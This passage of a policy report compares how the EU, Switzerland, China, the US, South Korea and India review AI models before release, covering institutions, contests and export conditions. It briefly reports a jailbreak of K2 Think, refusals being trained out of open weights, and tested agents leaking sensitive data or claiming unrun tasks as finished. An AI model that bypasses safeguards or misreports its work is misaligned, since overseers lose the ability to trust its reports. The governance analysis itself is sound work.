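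The AI Act's defence exemption leaves a larger gap in safety review at the gigafactories. The tender allows defence-related research and other sensitive work there, but requires stronger cybersecurity and physical protection for it. A purely military system trained at a site could meet those requirements and still be exempt from the Act's safety duties. The armed service responsible for it might test it thoroughly, but the AI Office would have no authority over the system.

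The Commission also has a conflict of interest. It helps to fund the gigafactories, sits on the public body overseeing each one and wants Europe to lead in AI, while its AI Office enforces the rules on the models trained there. For now the conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because most of the leading developers are American and the European Commission gains nothing from when they release their models. The conflict would become harder to manage if a European company trained a frontier model with free public computing time and the AI Office found a fault in it just before launch.

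A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission chooses the panel's members and decides what to do about an alert.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission kept the August 2025 start date for rules on general-purpose models, but in November it proposed postponing other duties. It presented the proposal as part of an effort to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the regulatory burden.

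*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) put the postponement into law in July 2026. The delay mainly affects "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
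| National "sandboxes", where companies try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The new dates come from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, and the National Law Review confirms the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems.

The final law gives a more practical reason for the delay than competitiveness. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. Companies can't easily prove that they meet unfinished standards. Still, the law's claim that it does not reduce protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will have fewer rights than under the original timetable.

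The postponement did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, so it should not weaken testing for dangerous abilities. The same law gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many products built on a developer's own model, and banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. It also called on the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, but left funding to the normal budget process.

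The Commission's decision in February 2025 to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability may matter as much in the long run. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Developers would then have borne a larger share of the loss, which, by the earlier break-even calculation, would have given them reason to conduct longer reviews.

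### Apertus without a commercial deadline

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Switzerland is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the model's developers had more freedom than most in Europe.

The team disclosed much more than a company normally would. It published the weights, the training code, the methods for assembling the data, and copies of the model from different stages of training, which other researchers can use to look for when a behaviour appeared. The team also respected websites' requests not to be used for AI training, even if a site made the request after its pages had been collected, and chose a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat long passages from memory.

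The team ran safety benchmarks for bias, toxic language and willingness to answer harmful requests, and published the scores. The harmful-request benchmarks measure how often the model refuses, which is useful to know if a public office will run it as a chatbot. But anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, so these benchmarks are a poor measure of what a determined user could get from the model.

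More demanding tests would probably have found little, because Apertus was not at the frontier. Researchers usually estimate the calculations needed to train a model like this as follows:

> calculations = 6 × parameters × words and word fragments in the training data

Training the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, or 63 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The light testing was therefore defensible, but a successor trained with ten times as much computation would need more testing.

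The universities had announced in July that Apertus would appear in late summer, but no investors were waiting for it, and a month's delay would have done them little harm. The lack of commercial pressure shows most clearly in what they published, much of which a company would have treated as a trade secret. But it did not give anyone outside the project a way to stop the release. Independent researchers can examine almost everything about the model, but they could only start once it was public.

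### China's test before launch

China requires advance approval for generative AI services offered to the public there that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes nearly every general chatbot. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch.

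The provider does the first round of testing or hires someone to do it. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Officials there test the model with their own questions, and the file then goes to the national office for a decision. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Companies that build a product on somebody else's approved model can use a simpler registration.

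A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 types of risk to test for:

- Eight come under "core socialist values". This heading covers calls to overthrow the government and damage to the national image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography.
- Nine concern discrimination.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation.
- Five concern business offences, such as stealing trade secrets.
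- Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each type of risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. In a bank of the minimum size, at least a fifth of the questions must concern socialist values. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics.

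The 31 types do not include biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking or deception by the model itself. The standard urges providers to pay attention to these dangers but sets no test for them. A provider passes the main content test if at least 90 percent of a random sample of 1,000 answers are acceptable. That pass mark allows up to 100 bad answers, which may be tolerable if they are rude or inaccurate, but not if even one gives a working recipe for a nerve agent.

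The rules also leave out models that companies or research institutes use without offering them to the public. Because the duty applies to services, it does not clearly cover posting a model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do.

### What changed in China in 2025 and 2026

Providers in China have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A national standard for generative AI services took effect that November, giving the 2024 requirements firmer official status. In December 2025, the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including safeguards against emotional dependence. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for both faster development and better risk monitoring.

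Dangerous abilities received more attention in official guidance. In September 2025 a standards committee published the second version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Experts close to the Chinese system now want stricter testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set limits in advance and keep the means to shut a system down. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, among others, but the report does not represent the Chinese government's views, and it excludes military AI. Qiao and colleagues also examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks,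 and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation or verification. Similar criticism would apply to Europe's late standards.

### Can a state review its own programme?

China's regulator can stop companies from releasing AI products to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, five and a half months later and two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Part of that wait came from the lack of rules, so the review itself took less time. Even so, the government was prepared to delay a leading national product while American companies were pulling ahead.

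Competition influenced China's rules on generative AI. The first draft, from April 2023, would have required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate. The final version required them only to take effective steps to make it more accurate, and exempted research. The regulator issued the rules jointly with the national planning, science and industry authorities, which are responsible for promoting AI.

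The regulator is separate from those authorities, which makes it more independent than the Atomic Energy Commission's own safety staff were. But it also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission, and the same leaders set the goals for AI development and decide what counts as harm. They have good reason to support a veto over political content, because a chatbot that criticises the party threatens them directly. Blocking a model that they want for national strength, on the grounds that it has a dangerous scientific ability, would test the regulator's independence much more. The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not its reasons for refusing others, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever held back a model because of such an ability.

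The review can also cause harm. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty* describes an experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, which found that DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than ChatGPT or Google's Gemini but suppressed it more aggressively. A user with a legitimate question is worse off because the model met the state's requirements. Making the review more independent of the government would therefore make it easier to object to dangerous models and harder to censor useful ones.

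### Conditions on chips for the Emirates

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the Emirates' AI plans. American officials worried that G42 might pass advanced technology to China, and the company had promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. According to Just Security, members of Congress and the Biden administration had also scrutinised G42's apparent ties to companies that make surveillance tools and spyware.

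Microsoft and G42 signed what they called a binding assurance agreement, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement committed the companies to follow American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The companies did not publish the text when they announced the agreement, so the promise about responsible AI is hard to assess. Their public description included no independent test of G42's models, and Microsoft is in an awkward position to enforce the agreement because it also invests in G42 and supplies it.

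The conditions on American chip exports are narrower. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements meant to keep the chips away from China and other unauthorised users. Under the conversion table in the gigafactory tender, 35,000 GB300s are equivalent to about 159,000 H100s, well above the minimum for Europe's largest sites. The closest the department came to regulating models was guidance in May 2025, which warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

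These conditions improve safety by making models harder to steal. But they do not require anyone to find out what an Emirati model can do, and a licence that keeps chips from China does not stop the Emirati government from using them for its own surveillance.

| Question | EU AI Office | Apertus's own team | China's internet regulator | US Commerce Department, on the Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
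| Who appoints and pays it? | The Commission, which also helps fund the gigafactories | The universities that built the model | The Chinese state and the Communist Party | The American government |
| What may it see? | Developers' documents, and the model if it opens an evaluation | Everything | The provider's tests and the working service | Customers, security measures and the location of chips |
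| Does it report before the decision? | It can raise concerns, but a full evaluation may come later | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the chips leave |
| Can it stop or delay? | It can restrict or withdraw a model but need not approve it first | Yes | Yes | It can stop chips but not a model's release |
| May it publish? | Yes, without trade secrets | Yes | It lists approved services | It announces some approvals but keeps licence details confidential |

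Control over chips reveals little about the software that runs on them, as the Emirates' own models show. In September 2025 a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, an open reasoning model. They built it on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, while G42 was promising Washington that it would keep its distance from Chinese technology. A security researcher reported bypassing K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release. The model was too small to add much danger, but a more capable one could have gone through the same process.

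At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, G42 and other AI companies promised to set limits on dangerous abilities in their models. In February 2025, G42 published a safety framework that covers the risk of models helping with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The framework calls for testing and for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, which is closer to a safety review than anything in the chip licences. But G42 applies the framework itself. The American government could require outside testing before the next shipment of chips.

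## National AI models in India and South Korea, 2024 to 2026

In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver, from its national AI contest for using components that someone else had trained. Outside experts had read the teams' training logs to check how they built their models. The same rule would have excluded Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, which was built on a Chinese model. Safety probably counted for about two of the 100 points in the contest's scoring. India also funds its own models, and in both countries the ministry that funds the developers oversees the safety institute that might test their work.

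### Five teams and two winners

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the startup Upstage. The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project* reports an initial investment of about 200 billion won ($136 million) for processors, data and research staff. Each consortium aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's top models. The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months until two remained in the first half of 2027.

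The ministry had planned the first evaluation for December 2025 but moved it to the first half of January because some teams could not get their processors to run at full speed. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also competing, supplied the processors. The ministry called such problems a normal part of building large models. Since it could delay the evaluation a few weeks for hardware, it could probably allow a similar delay for a safety test.

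In both rounds so far, teams have competed for 100 points:

| Part of the score | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 points: 20 for widely used international tests, 10 for tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), 10 for targets specific to each team | 40 points: 25 for an international index, 15 for NIA tests |
| Outside experts | 35 points | 35 points |
| Users | 25 points, from 49 specialist users | 25 points: 15 from 49 heads of AI startups, 10 from 185 members of the public |
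| Minimum requirement | Originality | Originality |

LG AI Research won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams.

### What counts as built from scratch

Naver Cloud broke the rules with its encoders, the parts of a model that turn video or sound into numbers the rest of the model can use. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, Naver used open-source encoders with no licensing restrictions. The ministry, however, required teams to start with fresh weights and train them on their own data. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said a team could use an existing open model only if it completely reset and rebuilt the weights and could prove it had done so.

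The ministry's definition of originality had three parts. The technical part required a team to develop its own architecture, data and training process. The policy part barred outsiders from holding a licence that limited the country's control over the model. The ethical part covered openness and respect for open-source licences.

Naver had a reasonable case on the second part. Nobody could take back an encoder it had downloaded under a permissive licence, so the model did not make South Korea dependent on a foreign supplier as rented computing does. Training a replacement would also use processor time that the team could spend on something new. But a country that always borrows its encoders will not learn to make them, and the contest was partly meant to build that skill. Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin.

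The originality rule may also help with safety. A team that has trained every part of its model has the data and records it needs to investigate a fault, whereas a team using borrowed weights may not know where a behaviour came from. This benefit is only a by-product of the rule, and a model developed entirely in Korea can still produce instructions for making a nerve agent.

Several teams were accused of plagiarism after they unveiled their models in December, and the ministry evidently thought their claims of originality were worth checking. The ten specialists who enforced the rule came from industry, universities and research institutes, and had unusually good access. They examined the teams' technical reports and training logs before the ministry decided which teams would stay. A safety reviewer would want much the same material, preferably along with the finished model.

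NC AI was also eliminated in January. That left three teams, but the ministry had wanted four, so it reopened one place, which the startup Motif Technologies took.

### About two points for safety

In both rounds, safety was scored as one field of the NIA's benchmark. The August version covered seven fields: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The whole benchmark was worth 15 points out of 100 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). If the seven fields counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points.

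Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the results about how safe any of the models was. The ministry published the average score on this benchmark, 13.05, and the highest, SK Telecom's 13.4. With the fields weighted equally, a model with full marks in six fields and zero for safety would have scored about 12.9, just below the average. This does not mean that any team scored zero for safety, but outsiders could not tell from the published scores if one had.

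The largest benchmark was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a private testing company compiles from nine tests. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026) lists the tests, which cover professional tasks, banking tools, programming, scientific code, difficult general questions, science, physics, factual accuracy and long documents. The accuracy test checks whether a model makes things up, which matters for safety in a hospital or a tax office. None of the nine measures whether a model will help someone build a weapon or evade human control. Some of the science tests reward knowledge that a safety tester would want to examine more closely.

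The experts awarded 10 points for development strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider benefits. Their criteria did not include safety either.

The ministry treated originality as a condition of staying in the contest, so Naver could not make up for its encoders with a strong result in mathematics. A team could have made up for poor safety results that way, because safety counted as part of the total score.

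Giving safety a low weight can be defended because the Korean models, like the other sovereign models CNAS counted, lagged far behind the frontier and probably added little new danger. A low weight is tolerable if the test mainly compares how often chatbots are rude, but it is harder to justify as teams approach the 95 percent target, because a model that nearly matches the best in the world will have many of the same dangerous abilities. Several teams also published their first-round model weights, which nobody can take back.

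### How the team with the best benchmark score lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif's model had scored 47 on the international index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31.

The index accounted for a quarter of the total, so a lead of 16 index points over LG became a lead of only about four points in the contest. The gap between first and last place was five points in the user ratings and 2.4 in the expert ratings, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (안, 2026). The ministry said that Motif had fallen behind on its model's usability and usefulness.

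Before the decision, the ministry also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests. The company reported no sign of systematic memorisation. Officials were therefore willing to pause for an outside check, at least on suspicion of cheating.

Motif filed an objection and asked for detailed scores and criteria. It said it had received the lowest overall result despite the highest benchmark score (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The agency running the appeal dismissed it on 10 September. ZDNet Korea reported that the notice contained no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately. Motif had already said it would not return for the third round, whatever the outcome.

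The ministry had released the top score and the average for each category on 20 August. It said it had weighed fairness and transparency against the direct and indirect effects on the companies. Samsung's objections to publishing its workplace reports were also based on commercial harm. A bad safety finding would hurt a company's sales far more than a middling usability score, so a ministry that hesitates to publish usability scores will be even more reluctant to publish safety findings.

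Critics of the contest have mostly wanted better measures of performance. Specialists quoted in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) asked for the third round to include a wider range of benchmarks, measurable criteria for usability and a record of exactly which version each user had tried, but none proposed a minimum standard for safety. One wanted models to suit Korea's security needs as well as its language and factories. Another warned that giving a foreign leaderboard too much weight would mean spending the national budget on improving scores on it.

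### Officials from LG and Naver

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, ran LG AI Research until the summer of 2025. Ha Jung-woo led AI research at Naver Cloud before President Lee Jae-myung appointed him senior adviser on AI in June 2025. Few people have their experience, and a government that wanted to build models could hardly avoid recruiting from companies that already built them. South Korean law generally requires officials to report a conflict of interest and ask to stand aside when a decision involves an organisation they worked for in the two years before taking office.

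The ministry screened the contest's public panel for conflicts of interest. About 1,400 people applied to join, and the ministry drew 200 at random. It asked them to name their employers and make conflict-of-interest pledges, and excluded some of them. But it concluded that the panel's 10 points had not changed the outcome. The screening covered the least influential judges in the contest, whereas a conflict involving the minister could affect the rules.

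Nothing in the results shows that either man helped a former employer. Naver was among the first teams eliminated. LG came last on the international index in August but received the highest marks from both the experts and the public, though neither lead was large. The conflict would matter more if a safety tester found a serious fault in LG's model, because Bae's ministry would be responsible for announcing that the laboratory he used to run had built a dangerous model.

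### The Korea AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory under the science ministry (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). The ministry also runs the contest. In *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, the Washington think tank CSIS counted 14 staff in 2025 and doubted that so few people could cover testing, policy, standards, technology and diplomacy in much depth.

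The Korea AI Safety Institute does look for risks that the contest's main criteria leave out. The institute's description of its work, *AI Safety Assessment*, gives as examples models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has no authority to approve or halt a launch. 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*, interviewed its director, Kim Myung-joo, in November 2026. Kim said that the institute supplies evidence, and that companies and the government decide on releases. Kim named access to models before launch as an unsolved problem, since companies do not grant testers access simply because they want it.

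In August 2026 the science ministry confirmed that the institute had evaluated 42 models, none of them before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* reported that the institute also had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model early. The ministry replied that governments very rarely evaluate commercial models and publish the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never done so.

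Even if the ministry's count is right, it concerns publication, while the criticism was about timing. A government can publish its results or keep them private whenever it tests, but only an early test gives the developer a chance to fix a fault before users find it. The same article describes a British test of an unreleased OpenAI model, with published results, so the count also looks too strict.

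The institute tested the 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026, or about one every 12 days. For a staff of roughly that size, this pace suggests fairly standard tests rather than long investigations of each model. In May 2026 the institute published a list of the models and the kinds of test it had used, but not the models' results.

The main exception was Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, whose safety results the ministry released in December 2025. It did better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The comparison may be accurate, but it is flattering to Kanana because both foreign models were well over a year old by then. Buyers could not tell from it whether Kanana was as safe as the foreign models available that winter.

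Since June 2026 the institute's policy has been to publish as much as possible unless the developer refuses, though it may withhold a model's name. This is an improvement, but companies with good results have more reason to agree, so the named reports will probably make Korean AI look safer than it is. 이 also reports that some in the industry suspect officials withheld earlier results to hide the gap between foreign models and those in the national contest. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the institute will attract such suspicions as long as it sits inside the ministry responsible for delivering the programme.

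The report that accompanied the new policy shows that the staff can do useful work. With Singapore's institute, they tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Even agents that performed their tasks well looked up or shared sensitive information when they should not have, and some reported tasks as finished without running the tools. Both faults could easily go undetected in a contest that rewards completed tasks.

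Kim said in November that the institute had carried out a safety evaluation for the national contest, and had taken part in assessments before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI systems. The contest evaluation is welcome, but the published scoring rules gave it no points and no minimum mark. If it took place before August, the ministry's statement means that it came after the models' release. It could still have informed the decision on the next round of funding.

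### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and both promotes and regulates the industry. According to CSIS, systems likely to have a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights count as "high impact" and must meet strict safety requirements. These duties depend on how a model is used, so they may not arise until a hospital or bank builds a contest model into such a system, possibly long after the model's release.

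The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to maintain a system for handling accidents. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk.

The ministry's support for the third round gives an idea of how far away that is. It offered the remaining teams processors on the scale of 1,000 each for six months. If these are Nvidia B200s, each can do perhaps 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second in a real training run:

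> calculations = 1,000 processors × 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second × 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds = about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>

A team that spent all six months on a single training run would pass the European threshold but reach only about a seventh of the Korean one. It could add its own processors, but would need several times as many as it was allocated to reach the Korean threshold. The duties for the most powerful models are therefore unlikely to apply to the models the government is funding.

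Article 4 of the Act excludes uses for national defence and security, on the assumption that other agencies will deal with them. CSIS found no clear legal basis elsewhere for using AI in those fields. If the armed forces adopted a model that won the contest, the Act would not require a safety review of that use.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The electronics and IT ministry runs it. Computing received the largest share, 4,563 crore. "Safe and Trusted AI", one of the mission's seven parts, received 20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the budget. That money supports research on tools that, for example, detect bias or make a trained model forget particular data. Such tools could help a reviewer, but someone still has to apply them to a model before its release.

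On 1 March 2024, six days before the cabinet approved the mission, the ministry advised online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Startup founders and investors objected that this would hold back Indian developers. Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead of permission. The first version had a doubtful legal basis, and without a testing system, officials might have had little to rely on except the developer's word. Even so, dropping it left India without a general way to block the release of an unsafe model.

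In January 2025 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI safety institute. It is a hub, and universities and other partners do much of the research. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry released in November 2025, gave the institute a role in testing and in advising the government. They also proposed a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise it, and a national database of AI incidents. The guidelines, which list "Innovation over Restraint" among their seven principles, relied on existing laws and voluntary commitments and did not recommend a new AI law.

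The mission's best-known models appeared three months later, at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The ministry had chosen the startup Sarvam AI in April 2025 to build a sovereign language model, and subsidised its computing time. At the summit, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented Param2, which has 17 billion. Both developers focused on Indian languages, which foreign companies had served badly.

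Neither developer needed the safety institute's approval. Models of this size were well short of the frontier in 2026, so differences in safety between languages are a better reason to test them than the most severe risks. Kim notes that the same model can give safer answers in English than in Korean, or the reverse, and the problem must be larger in India, which has 22 officially recognised languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in Hindi might answer it in Santali, and a foreign tester would be unlikely to find out.

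Parliament has so far pushed towards speed, since its committee's complaint about slow spending in March 2026 was aimed at the same ministry.

### What the funders could ask for

| Question | Experts in the Korean contest | Korea AI Safety Institute | India's AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | The science ministry, which runs the contest | The science ministry, through a state laboratory | The electronics ministry, which runs the IndiaAI Mission |
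| What may it see? | Technical reports and training logs | Public models, and others if the developer agrees | The guidelines give it no legal right to see an unreleased model |
| Does it report before the decision? | Yes, before the next round of funding | Not before release, in any of the 42 evaluations counted by August 2026 | No rule requires it to |
| Can it stop or delay? | Its findings can cost a team its place but not stop a release | No | No |
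| May it publish? | Through the ministry, which released some scores | Yes, unless the developer refuses | The guidelines give it no protected right to |

Both governments could get earlier access to models without passing a law, because they provide support that developers want. South Korea expects to spend about 40 billion won on processors for each remaining team over six months. It could make that support conditional on the team giving the safety institute its finished model a few weeks before release. It has less leverage over foreign companies, whose cooperation agreements with the institute and the ministry are voluntary.

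A two-week test would cost a team little. Forty billion won over 26 weeks is about 1.5 billion a week, so the test would waste at most about 3 billion won, or roughly $2 million, if the processors stood idle the whole time. The team could instead use them to start on its next model. The institute might need more money than the teams would lose. Kim has asked the government for a sealed facility for testing models safely, and says that testing agents takes more computing power because each task is long and testers must repeat it.

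The ministry could also set a minimum safety standard for dangerous abilities, modelled on its originality rule, and give teams that fail time to fix their models and try again. It had not settled the third round's rules when it announced the August results, and said it would consult the three remaining companies first. Those companies have an interest in what the rules require, so it would help to consult the safety institute as well.

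The government is due to select the final two teams early in 2027. *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026) reports that it also intends to develop a top-tier model to compete globally. If that model succeeded, the argument that Korean models are too far behind to be dangerous would not apply to it.

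## The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

A national chatbot that is weaker than the leading commercial models probably adds little danger. A scientific model may add more, because it can be the best in the world at its own subject, such as designing proteins, even if it is weaker than those models at nearly everything else. The United States is building such scientific models through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Department of Energy runs the mission with its 17 national laboratories, three of which design nuclear weapons.

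### The executive order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the new effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the energy secretary to connect the government's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. AI agents on the platform would propose hypotheses, plan experiments and in some cases run them.

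The order set a tight timetable:

| Deadline | Date | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and factories that could run AI-directed experiments |
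| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the order, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

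The order sets detailed rules to control who can get at the platform. Wright must follow the rules on classified information, secure the supply chain and meet federal cybersecurity standards. Outside partners must comply with privacy and export-control rules, and anyone who wants access must meet "the highest standards of vetting".

The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "risk" appears only in the phrase "risk-based", applied to security measures. The closest it comes to a safety provision is the 240-day review of robotic laboratories, which had to cover the "technical and operational standards" the laboratories would need. Such standards could include limits on what an AI system may make or mix without a person's approval, but the order does not require any.

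The annual report must cover the platform's capabilities, progress in connecting the laboratories, users, research results, partnerships, and any further authority the mission needs. Wright submits it through Kratsios and the White House budget director. The order does not require an independent reviewer to contribute, or anyone to publish the report or send it to Congress. It also does not require officials to tell the president if they discover that a model has a dangerous ability, though they could.

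### The rules that still apply

Defenders of the order can reply that it did not need to mention safety because the Department of Energy already has many safety rules. An executive order cannot suspend a law, and this one repeatedly requires officials to act consistently with the law.

Several existing rules do cover Genesis experiments. Federal regulations govern nuclear safety and worker health at the Energy Department's sites, and the department can fine contractors who break them. Laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, accept inspections and have their staff vetted. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, reviews defence nuclear sites independently of the department. It cannot stop work, but it can publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

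These rules are strongest where a hazard has a physical location, such as a freezer where an inspector can count the vials and check the lock. A model trained on data about those vials may never be near a pathogen, and the person who misuses it may live in another country.

The closest existing rule for AI systems themselves is a White House budget office memo of April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not develop the AI review that assessment. But the reviewer can work for the same agency, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. Because the memo is about how agencies use AI, it is also a poor fit for a research model that the department might share with hundreds of institutions.

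Some laboratory rules are also easy to change. Many are the department's own orders, which it can revise without going to Congress. In January 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, reported that the department had rewritten its safety orders for a group of experimental reactors without public notice, cutting hundreds of pages. Shorter rules are not necessarily worse, but a delivery body that can rewrite its own safety requirements faces few outside checks.

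### Faster biology under unfinished rules

The most specific early warning came from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) welcomed the mission as a chance for the government to learn how to govern AI-enabled science, but pointed out that it was starting before the rules on dangerous biology were complete.

In May 2025 Trump had ordered a rewrite of those rules. The main concern was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. Kratsios's office had to do three things:

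- Replace the 2024 policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous or could otherwise be misused.
- Revise the rules on screening by companies that make DNA to order, which check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism.
- Write a strategy for research that the federal government does not fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered such work.

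By December 2025 agencies had banned some funding, but the government had not finished several of the larger tasks. Meanwhile, Genesis was combining large biological datasets, powerful models and automated laboratories. Sokhansanj and Arnold argued that this could speed up drug development and make dangerous pathogens easier to modify.

Faster experiments are harder to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests 20 versions of a protein a week by hand and a committee reviews its plans every four weeks. The committee can look at all 80 versions. If an AI system and a robot test 2,000 a week, there will be 8,000 versions by the next meeting, many of which nobody had thought of when the committee last met. The committee would have to approve a range of experiments in advance, and somebody would have to check that the system stayed within it.

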